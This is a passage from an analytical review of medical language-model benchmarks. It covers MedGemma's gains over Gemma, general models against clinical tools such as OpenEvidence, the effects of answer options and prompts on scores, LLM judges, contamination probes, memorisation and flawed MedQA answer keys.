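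MedXpertQA is a better test of whether the gains carry over, because MedGemma trained on none of its questions. The 27B model scored 10 points higher than Gemma there, but its result is the only one marked as using test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each answer, so some of its lead may come from that. MedGemma 4B, whose result has no such mark, scored 2.6 points higher than Gemma 4B. That is probably more than chance on 2,450 questions, but both 4B models scored close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The team also set MedGemma's temperature to 0 and left the other models at their default settings, which could have favoured MedGemma slightly.

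Sellergren and colleagues write that MedGemma improved on Gemma across all the benchmarks they evaluated, but in their own results MedGemma 4B scored 70.8% on MMLU's college biology questions, lower than Gemma 3 4B's 77.8%.

Larger or newer general models can still score higher than a medical one. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3% on MedQA, seven points above MedGemma 27B. Nananukul and Kejriwal later measured 91.9% for Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model a third of MedGemma's size, though with a different prompt. MedGemma is still useful to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers, but choosing a better general model can improve accuracy as much as medical training does.

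### General models against commercial clinical tools

Many doctors use products built around a language model. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, for example, answer doctors' questions using what they find in the medical literature or reference articles. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) first compared these two tools with the general models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, used the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

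The study had three parts. The first used 500 MedQA questions, and the second used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT during their work. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that both clinical tools did worse than all three general models on every part.

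Twelve US doctors rated the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. According to the article's *Peer Review File*, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate averaged 3.24 and 3.17, no better than Google's AI search summaries, which averaged 3.27. The differences between the general models and the other three systems were statistically significant, and every doctor scored the general models higher overall than the clinical tools.

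Factual knowledge seems to explain little of that gap. The number of harmful or invented statements did not differ significantly between the systems. The team later sorted the doctors' optional comments on low-scoring answers and found 4 factual errors for OpenEvidence and 3 each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. In the same comments, OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers and 12 of the 33 about missing safety information. It also scored worst on clarity, at 2.84. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models declined 1% to 3%.

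### Objections to the comparison

Two anonymous referees had criticised the first version of the study, which did not yet include the real clinical questions. One pointed out that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader and that another OpenAI model had ranked first. In reply, the team replaced the grader with a majority vote by GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude. This reduces the influence of any one company, but the new graders were also the three general models being tested. The referee still considered the arrangement circular, and the team agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as the main evidence.

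Both referees also warned that the general models might have seen the public benchmarks during training. The team addressed this with the real clinical questions, which the hospital had never published. The general models might also have found some MedQA answers during the test, because the team ran them with search tools switched on and many MedQA questions are available online.

The team also ran the systems under unequal conditions. They typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but used APIs for the general models, so hidden instructions and length limits could have differed. The team replied that the clinical tools offered no API. They declined a referee's suggestion to match the length or format of the answers because, they said, presentation affects how useful an answer is. They had also collected some of the clinical tools' answers in late 2025, months before they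 ran the newest general models.

Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that both vendors objected after publication. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. It alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had turned down the researchers' request to use its system in a competing hospital product. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study had no rigorous standard for a correct clinical answer. The team had released its scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set of 100.

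OpenEvidence also claimed that the benchmarks were contaminated, and it entered common benchmark questions into other language models to support this claim (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*). Yet in September 2026, the company's new Darwin model reportedly got a perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If contamination makes MedQA a poor test of general models, Darwin's score needs the same scrutiny.

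Two later studies favoured the clinical tools. Palmer describes one led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, in which doctors rated OpenEvidence above three general models on more than 600 questions. OpenEvidence had proposed the study, supplied the questions from its own users and, Spichak adds, paid the doctors who rated the answers. The NYU questions came from people using a version of GPT and were much shorter. In both the Feng and NYU studies, the winners included the kind of system that users had originally written the questions for.

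The other study, by the ARISE research network, measured harm with a benchmark based on real requests for specialist advice. Four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The ranking of general and clinical systems therefore depends on the questions and on whether researchers score clarity, completeness or harm.

None of these studies isolates the effect of medical training. The vendors do not disclose how their systems work, and the results could reflect the underlying model, the search system or the hidden instructions. A good or poor result for OpenEvidence would therefore not show whether medical fine-tuning had worked.

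### Exam scores, answer format and clinical usefulness

Medical training can also change how reliably a model gives an answer in the required form. Jeong and colleagues repeated their exam comparisons, this time taking the option letter each model rated most probable as its answer, so a model could no longer lose marks by rambling or naming two options. In the zero-shot comparisons, the medical models' losses fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and their wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Many of the earlier losses were therefore due to badly formatted answers, and not necessarily to forgotten medical knowledge.

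A medical model can also gain an advantage by answering in the right format. On the clinical notes, Clinical Camel won 87.5% of its zero-shot comparisons with Llama 2, and Med42-v1-70B won 75%. Both had been trained on conversations or instructions, but this version of Llama 2 had not been trained to follow instructions and did not reliably produce a usable answer without examples. Jeong and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the gains. A developer could get the same benefit by training the model to follow instructions, without any medical content.

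There is limited direct evidence on whether medical training makes a model more clinically useful. When doctors rated answers to open-ended medical questions, they judged 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's answers inaccurate, compared with 18.5% of Gemma 3 4B's. With only 130 questions, that difference could easily be chance. Sellergren and colleagues also trained MedGemma 27B on questions about synthetic patient records and found that it improved at answering such questions, especially those that required connecting information from several records. This task is much closer to clinical work, but the improvement came from training on the task itself.

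Fine-tuning most consistently improves performance on tasks like those in the training data. For MedGemma, those tasks included the benchmarks themselves, so its higher MedQA score is weak evidence that it would be more useful to a doctor than Gemma. Sellergren and colleagues advise developers to compare MedGemma with other base models on their intended task.

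## How much of the score comes from the multiple-choice format and the prompt?

For the MedQA and MedMCQA scores compared so far, the models were given the answer options. In a clinic, there is no list of four diagnoses guaranteed to include the right one, so it matters how much of a score depends on having the list.

Multiple-choice options let a model guess, and it guesses better after ruling out some of the wrong ones. A model may also recognise an answer that it would not have produced unaided. For example, one MedQA question describes a 61-year-old man who passes little urine two weeks after doctors put a stent in a coronary artery. The answer is cholesterol embolization, in which fragments of fatty plaque block small blood vessels, and it is easier to identify when it is one of four choices. The options also show how specific an answer should be, and their wording sometimes reveals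 the answer.

### What the options reveal without the question

Researchers can test for such giveaways by hiding the question and showing only the options. Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) did this in *PersianMedQA* with questions from Iran's national medical residency exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview chose the right option 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. It did best in medical ethics, at 46.8%, where an option that mentions informed consent is likely to be right and one that proposes withholding information from the patient is easy to rule out. With the questions visible, the same model scored 82.4%, so the options alone account for only a small part of its margin over chance.

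Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, ran the same kind of test on MedQA and MedMCQA with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B. The models scored between 36.6% and 44.1%. The 25% chance level is slightly too low a baseline, because the right answers are not spread evenly over the letters. Always answering A would score 32.2% on MedMCQA's validation questions. But the models weren't simply favouring A, because they still scored between 35.1% and 42.7% when the team moved the right option to D on every question.

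Some of these correct answers came from medical inference. From the options of a foot brace, two operations and "reassurance", GPT-5-mini inferred that the hidden question concerned a baby's inward-turning foot, which usually corrects itself, and rightly chose reassurance. Others were lucky guesses, as when the question was about how quickly alginate gel sets and the model picked the right time after recalling how long a muscle relaxant lasts. The prompt also told the models that they had trained on the dataset and should recall the answer from memory, so the scores may include some memorised answers.

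### Accuracy when the options are withheld

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. PubMedQA was unsuitable for this test because its options are always yes, no and maybe.

| Model | MedQA, with and without options (%) | MedMCQA, with and without options (%) | Fall over all three benchmarks (points) |
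|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 → 76.5 | 83.8 → 52.1 | 23.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8 → 65.6 | 80.8 → 47.6 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 → 70.2 | 83.8 → 48.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 35.1 | 58.4 → 26.0 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 → 55.2 | 74.1 → 36.8 | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0 → 56.1 | 79.7 → 38.3 | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5 → 43.1 | 73.0 → 32.6 | 40.0 |
| Average of twelve models | 88.0 → 59.3 | 76.3 → 40.7 | 31.3 |

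The two MedGemma models fell most, which Nananukul and Kejriwal take as a sign that medically trained models rely more on the options, but the evidence for this is weak. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, exactly the average. The MedGemma models also wrote far less without the options. Counting both prompt and answer, MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without. Qwen 3.5 9B, the general model with the largest fall, went from about 5,700 to 530. These models may have lost accuracy partly because they reasoned less.

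The prompts also seem to have changed. Mistral Large 3 used about 400 tokens per question in total without the options, but with them its prompts alone probably averaged nearly 1,600. Neither the four short options nor the PubMedQA abstracts, which are counted only in the larger figure, can account for that difference. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the two conditions as identical apart from the options, but some of the 31-point fall could come from the shorter prompt.

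Removing the options also widened the average gap between each developer's larger and smaller model, from 10.1 to 13.4 points. On this evidence, a hospital that chose a small model instead of a larger one would add more errors in open-ended use than the exam scores suggest. The wider gap does not show that small models depend more on the options, because scores close to 100% leave less room for a gap. Odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, are less affected by that ceiling. Based on the average scores, the larger models' odds were about 2.0 times those of the smaller ones with the options and 1.7 times without them.

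### How reliable was the judge?

Free-text answers are hard to mark automatically because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore used a second language model, Claude Sonnet 5, as a judge. They gave it the question, the text of the recorded answer and the tested model's reply, and used it to check whether the two answers matched.

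One outside expert, a licensed veterinarian, then reviewed 25 of the judge's acceptances and 25 of its rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts and called the other borderline, a case where the judge had accepted "DNA damage" but the answer key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. The veterinarian also flagged two answer keys that looked wrong.

This check makes a high error rate unlikely, but 25 rejections are too few to rule out a lower one. Even if all 25 were right, the judge could be wrong in up to about 11% of its rejections. Since it rejected about half of all answers, errors at that rate would lower the average score by five or six points. The veterinarian also saw each verdict and the judge's reason before rating it, which may have encouraged agreement. A physician would have been a better choice for questions about human patients.

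### How much of the fall does guessing explain?

The formula for blind guessing, $p + (1-p)/4$ with four options, also works in reverse. An accuracy of 82.3% implies that the share of answers the model knows is

$$p = \frac{0.823 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.764.$$

The model would know 76.4% of the answers and gain 5.9 points from guessing. Guessing therefore accounts for about 6 of the 31 points, leaving about 25 unexplained.

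Real models guess better than this. If they picked the right option 40% of the time when they did not know the answer, roughly the rate in the options-only tests, $p$ would be 70.5% and guessing would explain about 12 points. If they could always narrow the choice to two, guessing would explain about 18 points. It would explain the whole fall only if they chose correctly on about 64% of the questions they could not answer without the options. They might reach that rate by eliminating wrong options and recognizing right ones, but only if they did not know the answer to any question where the judge rejected their response.

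### Questions that need their options

Some questions make no sense without their answer options. One from MedMCQA asks which of four options is not a way that biofilm-forming bacteria resist antibiotics. Without the list, almost anything that bacteria do not do would be a correct answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not remove such questions.

Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 discard questions that depended on their options and reword the final sentence of the others so that each could stand alone. They kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, but only about 3,000 of the 4,183 from MedMCQA. Questions that can't be answered without options can therefore explain very little of the fall in MedQA accuracy when the options are removed. They can explain more of the fall on MedMCQA, but still leave much of it unexplained. Nananukul and Kejriwal's models averaged 76.3% on MedMCQA with options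 and 40.7% without. If 28% of the questions needed their options and the models got all of those wrong, accuracy on the others would have been about 57%, still far below the average with options.

But scores fell much less in the tests by Cocchieri and colleagues. Without the options, GPT-5-mini's average over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU fell only from 90.6% to 85.8%. All six small models scored higher without options, including MedGemma 4B, which rose from 64.6% to 69.9%. Three models appear in both studies. The table compares the two general ones and leaves out MedGemma 4B, whose scores in the two studies differed by 15 to 20 points even with the options visible. In the table, "strict" is Nananukul and Kejriwal's grading and "lenient" is Cocchieri and colleagues'.

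| Model and benchmark | Strict: with and without options (%) | Lenient: with and without options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedQA | 90.6 → 68.2 | 91.8 → 89.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedMCQA | 75.5 → 42.4 | 76.6 → 69.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 85.3 → 62.0 | 85.8 → 83.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 68.8 → 34.5 | 70.8 → 65.2 |

The studies' scores agree to within about two points when the models are given answer options, but differ by more than 20 points on MedQA when they aren't. Because the MedQA questions are almost the same across the studies, most of that difference must come from how the researchers worded the questions, ran the models and graded the answers.

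Grading methods differed greatly. In *ReMedQA*, a judge model saw all four options and matched each free-text answer to the closest one. When GPT-5-mini recommended olopatadine eye drops for an allergy, the judge matched the reply to ketotifen drops, a different drug of the same type. A judge that saw only the recorded answer might well have rejected the reply. If no option fitted, Gemini 2.5 Flash decided whether the answer was a valid alternative. A medical expert reviewed 200 of those decisions and found about 12% of them factually wrong.

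The lenient method probably gives too much credit and the strict method too little. Under the lenient method, weak models do better without options than with them, which is otherwise hard to explain. Removing the options could lower GPT-OSS 120B's MedQA score by anywhere from about 2 to 22 points, so the 31-point average fall does not measure missing knowledge.

### Does the model give the same answer in every format?

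Cocchieri and colleagues built their benchmark mainly to measure consistency. They gave each model seven versions of every question: the original, the open-ended version, one with the right option always at D, one without letters, one with Roman numerals, one that asked for the three wrong options, and one that replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options".

They define two metrics. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it settles on the same option in all seven, whether or not that option is right. If $a_{ij}$ is the model's answer to version $j$ of question $i$, and $k_i$ is the answer key, then over $N$ questions

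$$\text{ReAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_{i1}=\dots=a_{i7}=k_i], \qquad \text{ReCon} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_{i1}=\dots=a_{i7}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

| Model | Standard accuracy (%) | ReAcc (%) | ReCon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.1 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
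| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 45.6 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

These measures are strict. A model that answered each version correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a ReAcc of only 48%. The "None of the provided options" version also accounts for much of the reduction in ReAcc. Without it, GPT-5-mini's ReAcc rises to 72.4% and MedGemma 4B's to 24.9%.

That exclusion also changes the conclusion about medical training. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training makes models no more reliable, and with all seven versions, two of the three medical models did have a lower ReAcc than their general counterparts, but with six versions, all three had a higher ReAcc.

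Even trivial changes in format can affect accuracy, though not for every model. Labelling the options I to IV instead of A to D lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 9.8 points and left Gemini 2.5 Flash's unchanged. The medical content was the same, so the drop reflects how GPT-5-mini handled the labels.

### Short answers and ranked lists

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat et al., 2025) compared multiple choice with short free-text answers and ranked lists of possible answers, using 15 existing models and four benchmarks that included MedQA and MedMCQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 58.7% on multiple choice and 49.2% on short answers. When it could give a list, the list included the right answer 68.5% of the time, but the lists averaged 3.4 items, so this format gave the model several attempts.

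Seven of the 15 models scored at least three points higher on short answers than on multiple choice. Qwen2.5 7B scored 13.4% on multiple choice and 43.2% on short answers. Its multiple-choice score was below what guessing would get, which suggests that the scoring software often could not read its answers. AlphaMed, a medical model trained on multiple-choice questions, dropped from 40.5% on multiple choice to 9.5% on short answers. Small differences between the formats mean little because the team converted only the questions that made sense without the answer options, so the two sets of questions were not exactly the same.

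The study also shows that grading against a single recorded answer can penalise open-ended replies. Taveekitworachai and colleagues took 1,149 MedQA questions for which experts had recorded every answer they considered valid, then regraded ranked lists of answers from a model they had trained. Of the lists marked wrong under the original key, 43 (3.7% of all the questions) contained an answer the experts accepted. The regrading required nearly identical wording, so it would have missed valid answers phrased differently.

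### The order of the options and the wording of the prompt

The testing procedure can change a model's score substantially even when the answer options stay visible. MedGemma 4B scored 55.7% on MedMCQA in its developers' own tests, 57.8% in tests by Cocchieri and colleagues, 73.0% in tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, and 47.6% in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026). Some of these teams used only a sample of the questions, but sampling error cannot explain a 25-point range.

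Sadanandan and Behzadan measured the effects of format and prompt on the MedGemma models. They compared prompts using the 4B version and all 4,183 MedMCQA validation questions. The model scored 47.6% when asked directly for a letter. Asking for a chain of thought first lowered accuracy to 41.9%, and adding three worked examples to the direct prompt lowered it to 35.7%. With the examples, the model answered "A" to 76% of the questions.

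Chain of thought turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, a net loss of 238 answers, or 5.7 points. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the model often identifies the right idea and then abandons it. On a question about organophosphate poisoning, for instance, it named atropine as the antidote but chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

The procedure may have caused many of the other losses. Each response stopped after 256 tokens, and the software took the first valid letter it found as the answer. In one example from the paper, about a baby with white patches in the mouth, the response starts with option A, tuberculosis, describes it as rare in children, and reaches the token limit while discussing option B. The software recorded "A", although the response had not reached a conclusion. Such errors would also help explain why the share of "A" answers rose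 from 45.9% to 52.3% with chain of thought.

The paper reports accuracies of 47.6% and 41.9% for the two prompts, but its counts of right and wrong answers imply 54.1% and 48.4%. The difference between the prompts is 5.7 percentage points in both cases.

The results on option order are harder to reconcile. Rearranging the options changed 59.1% of MedGemma 4B's answers on average, and one rearrangement cut its accuracy to 20.2%, which is below chance. Yet when Sadanandan and Behzadan ran 1,000 questions in four orders for a separate experiment, accuracy averaged 45.1% and varied little. Cocchieri and colleagues found a smaller effect when they moved the correct option to D, which lowered MedGemma 4B's MedMCQA score by 5.6 points and the scores of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B by less than two points each. Option order probably affects weak models more, but the 59% figure needs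 replication.

### Does chain of thought hurt current reasoning models?

MedGemma 4B is a small medical model, and its result is weak evidence about reasoning models, which already think step by step without being told to. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to think step by step, its multiple-choice score fell by only 0.6 points.

The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 19.8 points, probably because of poor formatting rather than poor reasoning, since it lost only 1.7 points on short answers. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues found that chain of thought made both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 about two points more accurate on their Persian questions. The same instruction can therefore appear to help or harm the same model, depending on the rest of the prompt and how the software reads the answer.

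None of these three prompt studies included a general model released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who ran Qwen 3.5 9B on multiple-choice questions with its reasoning mode on and off. Their figures imply that reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 2.9 points, the opposite of what happened with MedGemma 4B.

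## Have models seen the questions before, and are the answer keys right?

A benchmark score can mislead even when the format and prompt suit the model. The questions may have been in the model's training data, which could raise its score without making it any better at medicine. Some answer keys are also wrong or debatable, which usually lowers the score of a model that answers correctly.

### How exam questions get into training data

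Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, some of which contain exam questions. These questions can come from the websites behind MedQA, from the public copies of MedQA and MedMCQA on Hugging Face (a site for sharing datasets and models), or from notes, forums and papers where students and researchers have copied them. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that contamination of benchmarks built from academic exams had grown substantially over three years, with up to 21% of their questions flagged. Contamination of Winogrande, a language test written from scratch, rose by only 0.2 points. Most of the copies included the answer.

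Some models gain more than others from having seen test questions in training. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) searched the training data of Meta's first Llama model for 13 general benchmarks. For eight of them, it marked more than half of the questions as contaminated on average. The benefit of contamination varied between benchmarks, and the larger Llama models usually gained more from the same amount.

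Checking directly whether a model has seen a question requires its training data. For text collections that anyone can search, *Infini-gram mini* (2025) looks up every 50-character stretch of a question that starts at the beginning of a word. The question counts as "dirty" if at least 80% of the stretches appear somewhere in the collection, and clean if fewer than 20% do. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models because the developers keep their training data private. Open weights alone don't make the check possible, because they don't include the training text.

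Google's developers could search the training data of their medical model, Med-PaLM 2, for benchmark questions. According to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), they counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in any training document. They recommended searching the data over probing a model from outside, because probing cannot conclusively measure contamination. Their search would still miss reworded questions.

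Other developers have checked for overlap only in the medical training data they added, not in the base model's earlier training data. *Med42* (2024) flagged 73 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions (5.7%) as similar to its fine-tuning data, and excluding them changed its two MedQA scores by only 0.5 and 0.6 points. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found almost no overlap and also tested its model on 100 new questions that physicians had written about 2025 guideline updates. The model scored 73.0% on these and averaged 75.1% on the benchmarks. *MedAgent-R1* concludes that this rules out inflation from memorisation, but the margin of error on 100 questions is about 9 points either way, and the new questions may not have been equally hard.

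The benchmarks also overlap with each other. *MedPsy* (2026) found questions from MedQA's training split in the test set of MedXpertQA, the harder benchmark on which MedGemma beat Gemma. MedGemma had trained on MedQA's training questions, so it may have already seen some of MedXpertQA's test questions.

### Can a model finish a question after seeing half of it?

When the training data is private, researchers can look for signs of memory in the model's output. For their study of GPT-4, Nori and colleagues devised a probe called MELD, the "memorization effects Levenshtein detector". It has four steps:

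1. Split the text of a question into two halves.
2. Give the model the first half, with the temperature at 0, and let it write as many tokens as the second half contains.
3. Compare what it wrote with the real second half, character by character.
4. Record a near-exact match if the two are at least 95% similar.

The similarity is

$$\ell = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of characters that match and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two texts. If each text has 200 characters and 190 of them match, the similarity is 380/400, or 95%.

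On SQuAD 2.0, a general benchmark of questions about encyclopedia passages, GPT-4 reproduced 17% of the questions with 99% overlap. On the two sets of official US practice questions, the overlap never reached 50%. Nori and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-4 had trained on the practice questions, partly because they were behind a paywall, but this was true of only one set. Nori and colleagues had downloaded the other from free PDFs on the exam's website.

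They describe MELD as having "high precision but unknown recall". A match is strong evidence that the model memorised the question, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it didn't see the question, because it may have learned the content or the answer without being able to recite the text. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), which used a variant of MELD on its own benchmark, also warns that heavy paraphrasing can escape detection.

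Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, used MELD to screen questions from eight medical datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. They left out the answer options and looked at both average similarity and near-exact matches. OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B scored higher, and some models reproduced question texts from MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro with over 95% accuracy. The team reviewed highly similar continuations for MedMCQA by hand and attributed some of them to standard medical phrasing rather than memory.

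Shao and colleagues then used OpenAI's models for their main comparisons because these seemed least likely to be contaminated. That is a reasonable precaution, but MELD cannot show that those models were trained on fewer of the questions, since they may just be less likely to reproduce text from their training data.

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar completion test on newer models in 2026. They gave twelve models the first halves of 180 questions, once with the benchmark's name and once with only a general description of the text as a medical exam question. If a model had stored the benchmark's text, the name might help it retrieve the rest. Including the name made almost no difference. Word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without. Near-verbatim completions were rare, at 10 out of 2,160 with the name and 4 without.

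### Rebuilding a question from its options

In their main probe, Nananukul and Kejriwal give the model only the four answer options and a hint about the type of exam, and prompt it to write the original question. They then use the judge model from their open-ended test to check whether the generated question means the same as the original. They again leave out PubMedQA.

Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt the most questions, 26.8% of the 2,576 from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, and Llama 3.1 8B rebuilt the fewest, 9.3%. In the normal multiple-choice test, the twelve models averaged 88.4% accuracy on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the rest.

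A model can rebuild a question without reciting it from memory. On average, the accepted versions contained only 18.5% of the original's words, with rarer words counting for more. A model can often infer the topic from the options, as GPT-5-mini did in the options-only tests. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it rated 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models rebuilding the questions were instructed to keep them short and not to invent patient details.

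The judge seems fairly reliable. It accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches. A more useful control would be to run the same probe on questions written after the models' training ended, which would show what share they could rebuild by inference alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report such a test.

Their MedBullets results are a partial substitute. The twelve models rebuilt about 20% of the questions in both MedBullets and MedQA. If they scored lower on MedBullets because its newer questions were unfamiliar, they should also have rebuilt fewer of those questions. So either MedBullets is just as familiar as MedQA and its questions are harder, or the probe mostly measures how much the options reveal.

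### How much could familiarity add to a score?

For a rough estimate, suppose that a model is familiar with a quarter of the questions and that familiarity makes it 7.4 points more accurate on those. The gain in its total score is

$$0.25 \times 7.4 = 1.85 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation with each model's own figures gives estimates of 0.9 to 1.8 points. The estimate varies little between models because those that rebuild fewer questions tend to have a larger accuracy gap.

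| Model | Questions rebuilt (%) | Accuracy on those (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 1.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 1.2 |

The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the whole gap, which is probably too pessimistic because easy questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the models that could rebuild it were not detectably more likely to answer it correctly. The gap doubled to 14.5 points when they withheld the answer options, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the odds of a right answer were about 1.8 times higher on the rebuilt questions in both formats.

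The estimate of 1.85 points also assumes that a model gains nothing from exposure to questions it cannot rebuild. This may be far too optimistic, because a model may have seen a question even if it cannot rebuild it. If a model had seen every question and gained 7.4 points on each, comparing rebuilt questions with the others would not reveal that its whole score was 7.4 points too high. So 1.85 points is the most that this probe can attribute to familiarity for a typical strong model, but the true effect could be larger. A gain of 1.85 points is much too small to explain a score of 94.7% on MedQA.

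### What models memorise during medical training

Researchers know some of the training data for open medical models, so they can test directly whether the models memorized it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, removed one answer option at random from questions in the MedQA and MedMCQA training sets. They asked models trained on those questions to supply the missing option and counted only exact matches.

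Llama 3 8B regenerated 6.5% of the missing MedQA options before fine-tuning and 9.4% after. On MedMCQA, it went from 14.2% to 21.0%. GPT-OSS 20B went from 14.2% to 18.8% on MedQA and from 11.3% to 16.5% on MedMCQA. Fine-tuning therefore added about 3 to 7 percentage points, and most of the matches did not depend on it. The untuned models may have seen the questions earlier, or they may have guessed a plausible option from the other three.

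Li and colleagues point out that the original LLaMA, whose fine-tuning data is public and contains neither benchmark, regenerated only 2.8% and 6.0%. This is consistent with the newer models having seen the benchmarks before, but LLaMA is also weaker and would be worse at guessing.

The published version of PMC-LLaMA 13B, a medical model, memorised far more, reproducing at least 30 consecutive tokens from 18.2% of the MedQA training questions. When Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, the figure was 3.0%, so they suspect that the original developers trained the model for too long. Excessive training is not the only cause, though, because in a separate experiment with hospital records, memorisation rose within the first few passes through the data, while the model's diagnoses were still improving.

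Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues tested whether Meditron 7B could reproduce long passages from the clinical guidelines and research abstracts in its earlier training data, both before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Of the passages that at least one version reproduced, 50% to 87% were reproduced by both, depending on the source and the length of the prompt. A medical model could therefore retain benchmark questions that its general base model memorised.

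Memorization can have more serious consequences than an inflated score. In the hospital experiment, Llama 3 8B reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, mostly dates, ages and names, after fine-tuning on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System.

The missing options came from training questions, so none of this measures contamination of the test scores. Meditron 7B's accuracy on the separate MedQA test questions rose from 27.0% to 47.1% after fine-tuning, so the model had learned something that applied to questions it wasn't fine-tuned on.

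### How many MedQA answers do physicians reject?

The best evidence on MedQA's answer keys comes from *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's paper on its medical model Med-Gemini. At least three US physicians reviewed each test question. They answered it, judged the recorded answer and noted any missing information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. The team then repeatedly sampled three reviews per question and, in the strict version of the analysis, excluded a question only if the three were unanimous.

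On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer key and 0.7% were ambiguous. If the physicians were right, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score at most about 97%, and less if it also lost marks on the incomplete questions. Under a looser rule that required only a majority, the team discarded up to 20.9% of the questions as uncertain. The estimated share of flawed questions therefore depends heavily on how much disagreement among physicians counts as a flaw.

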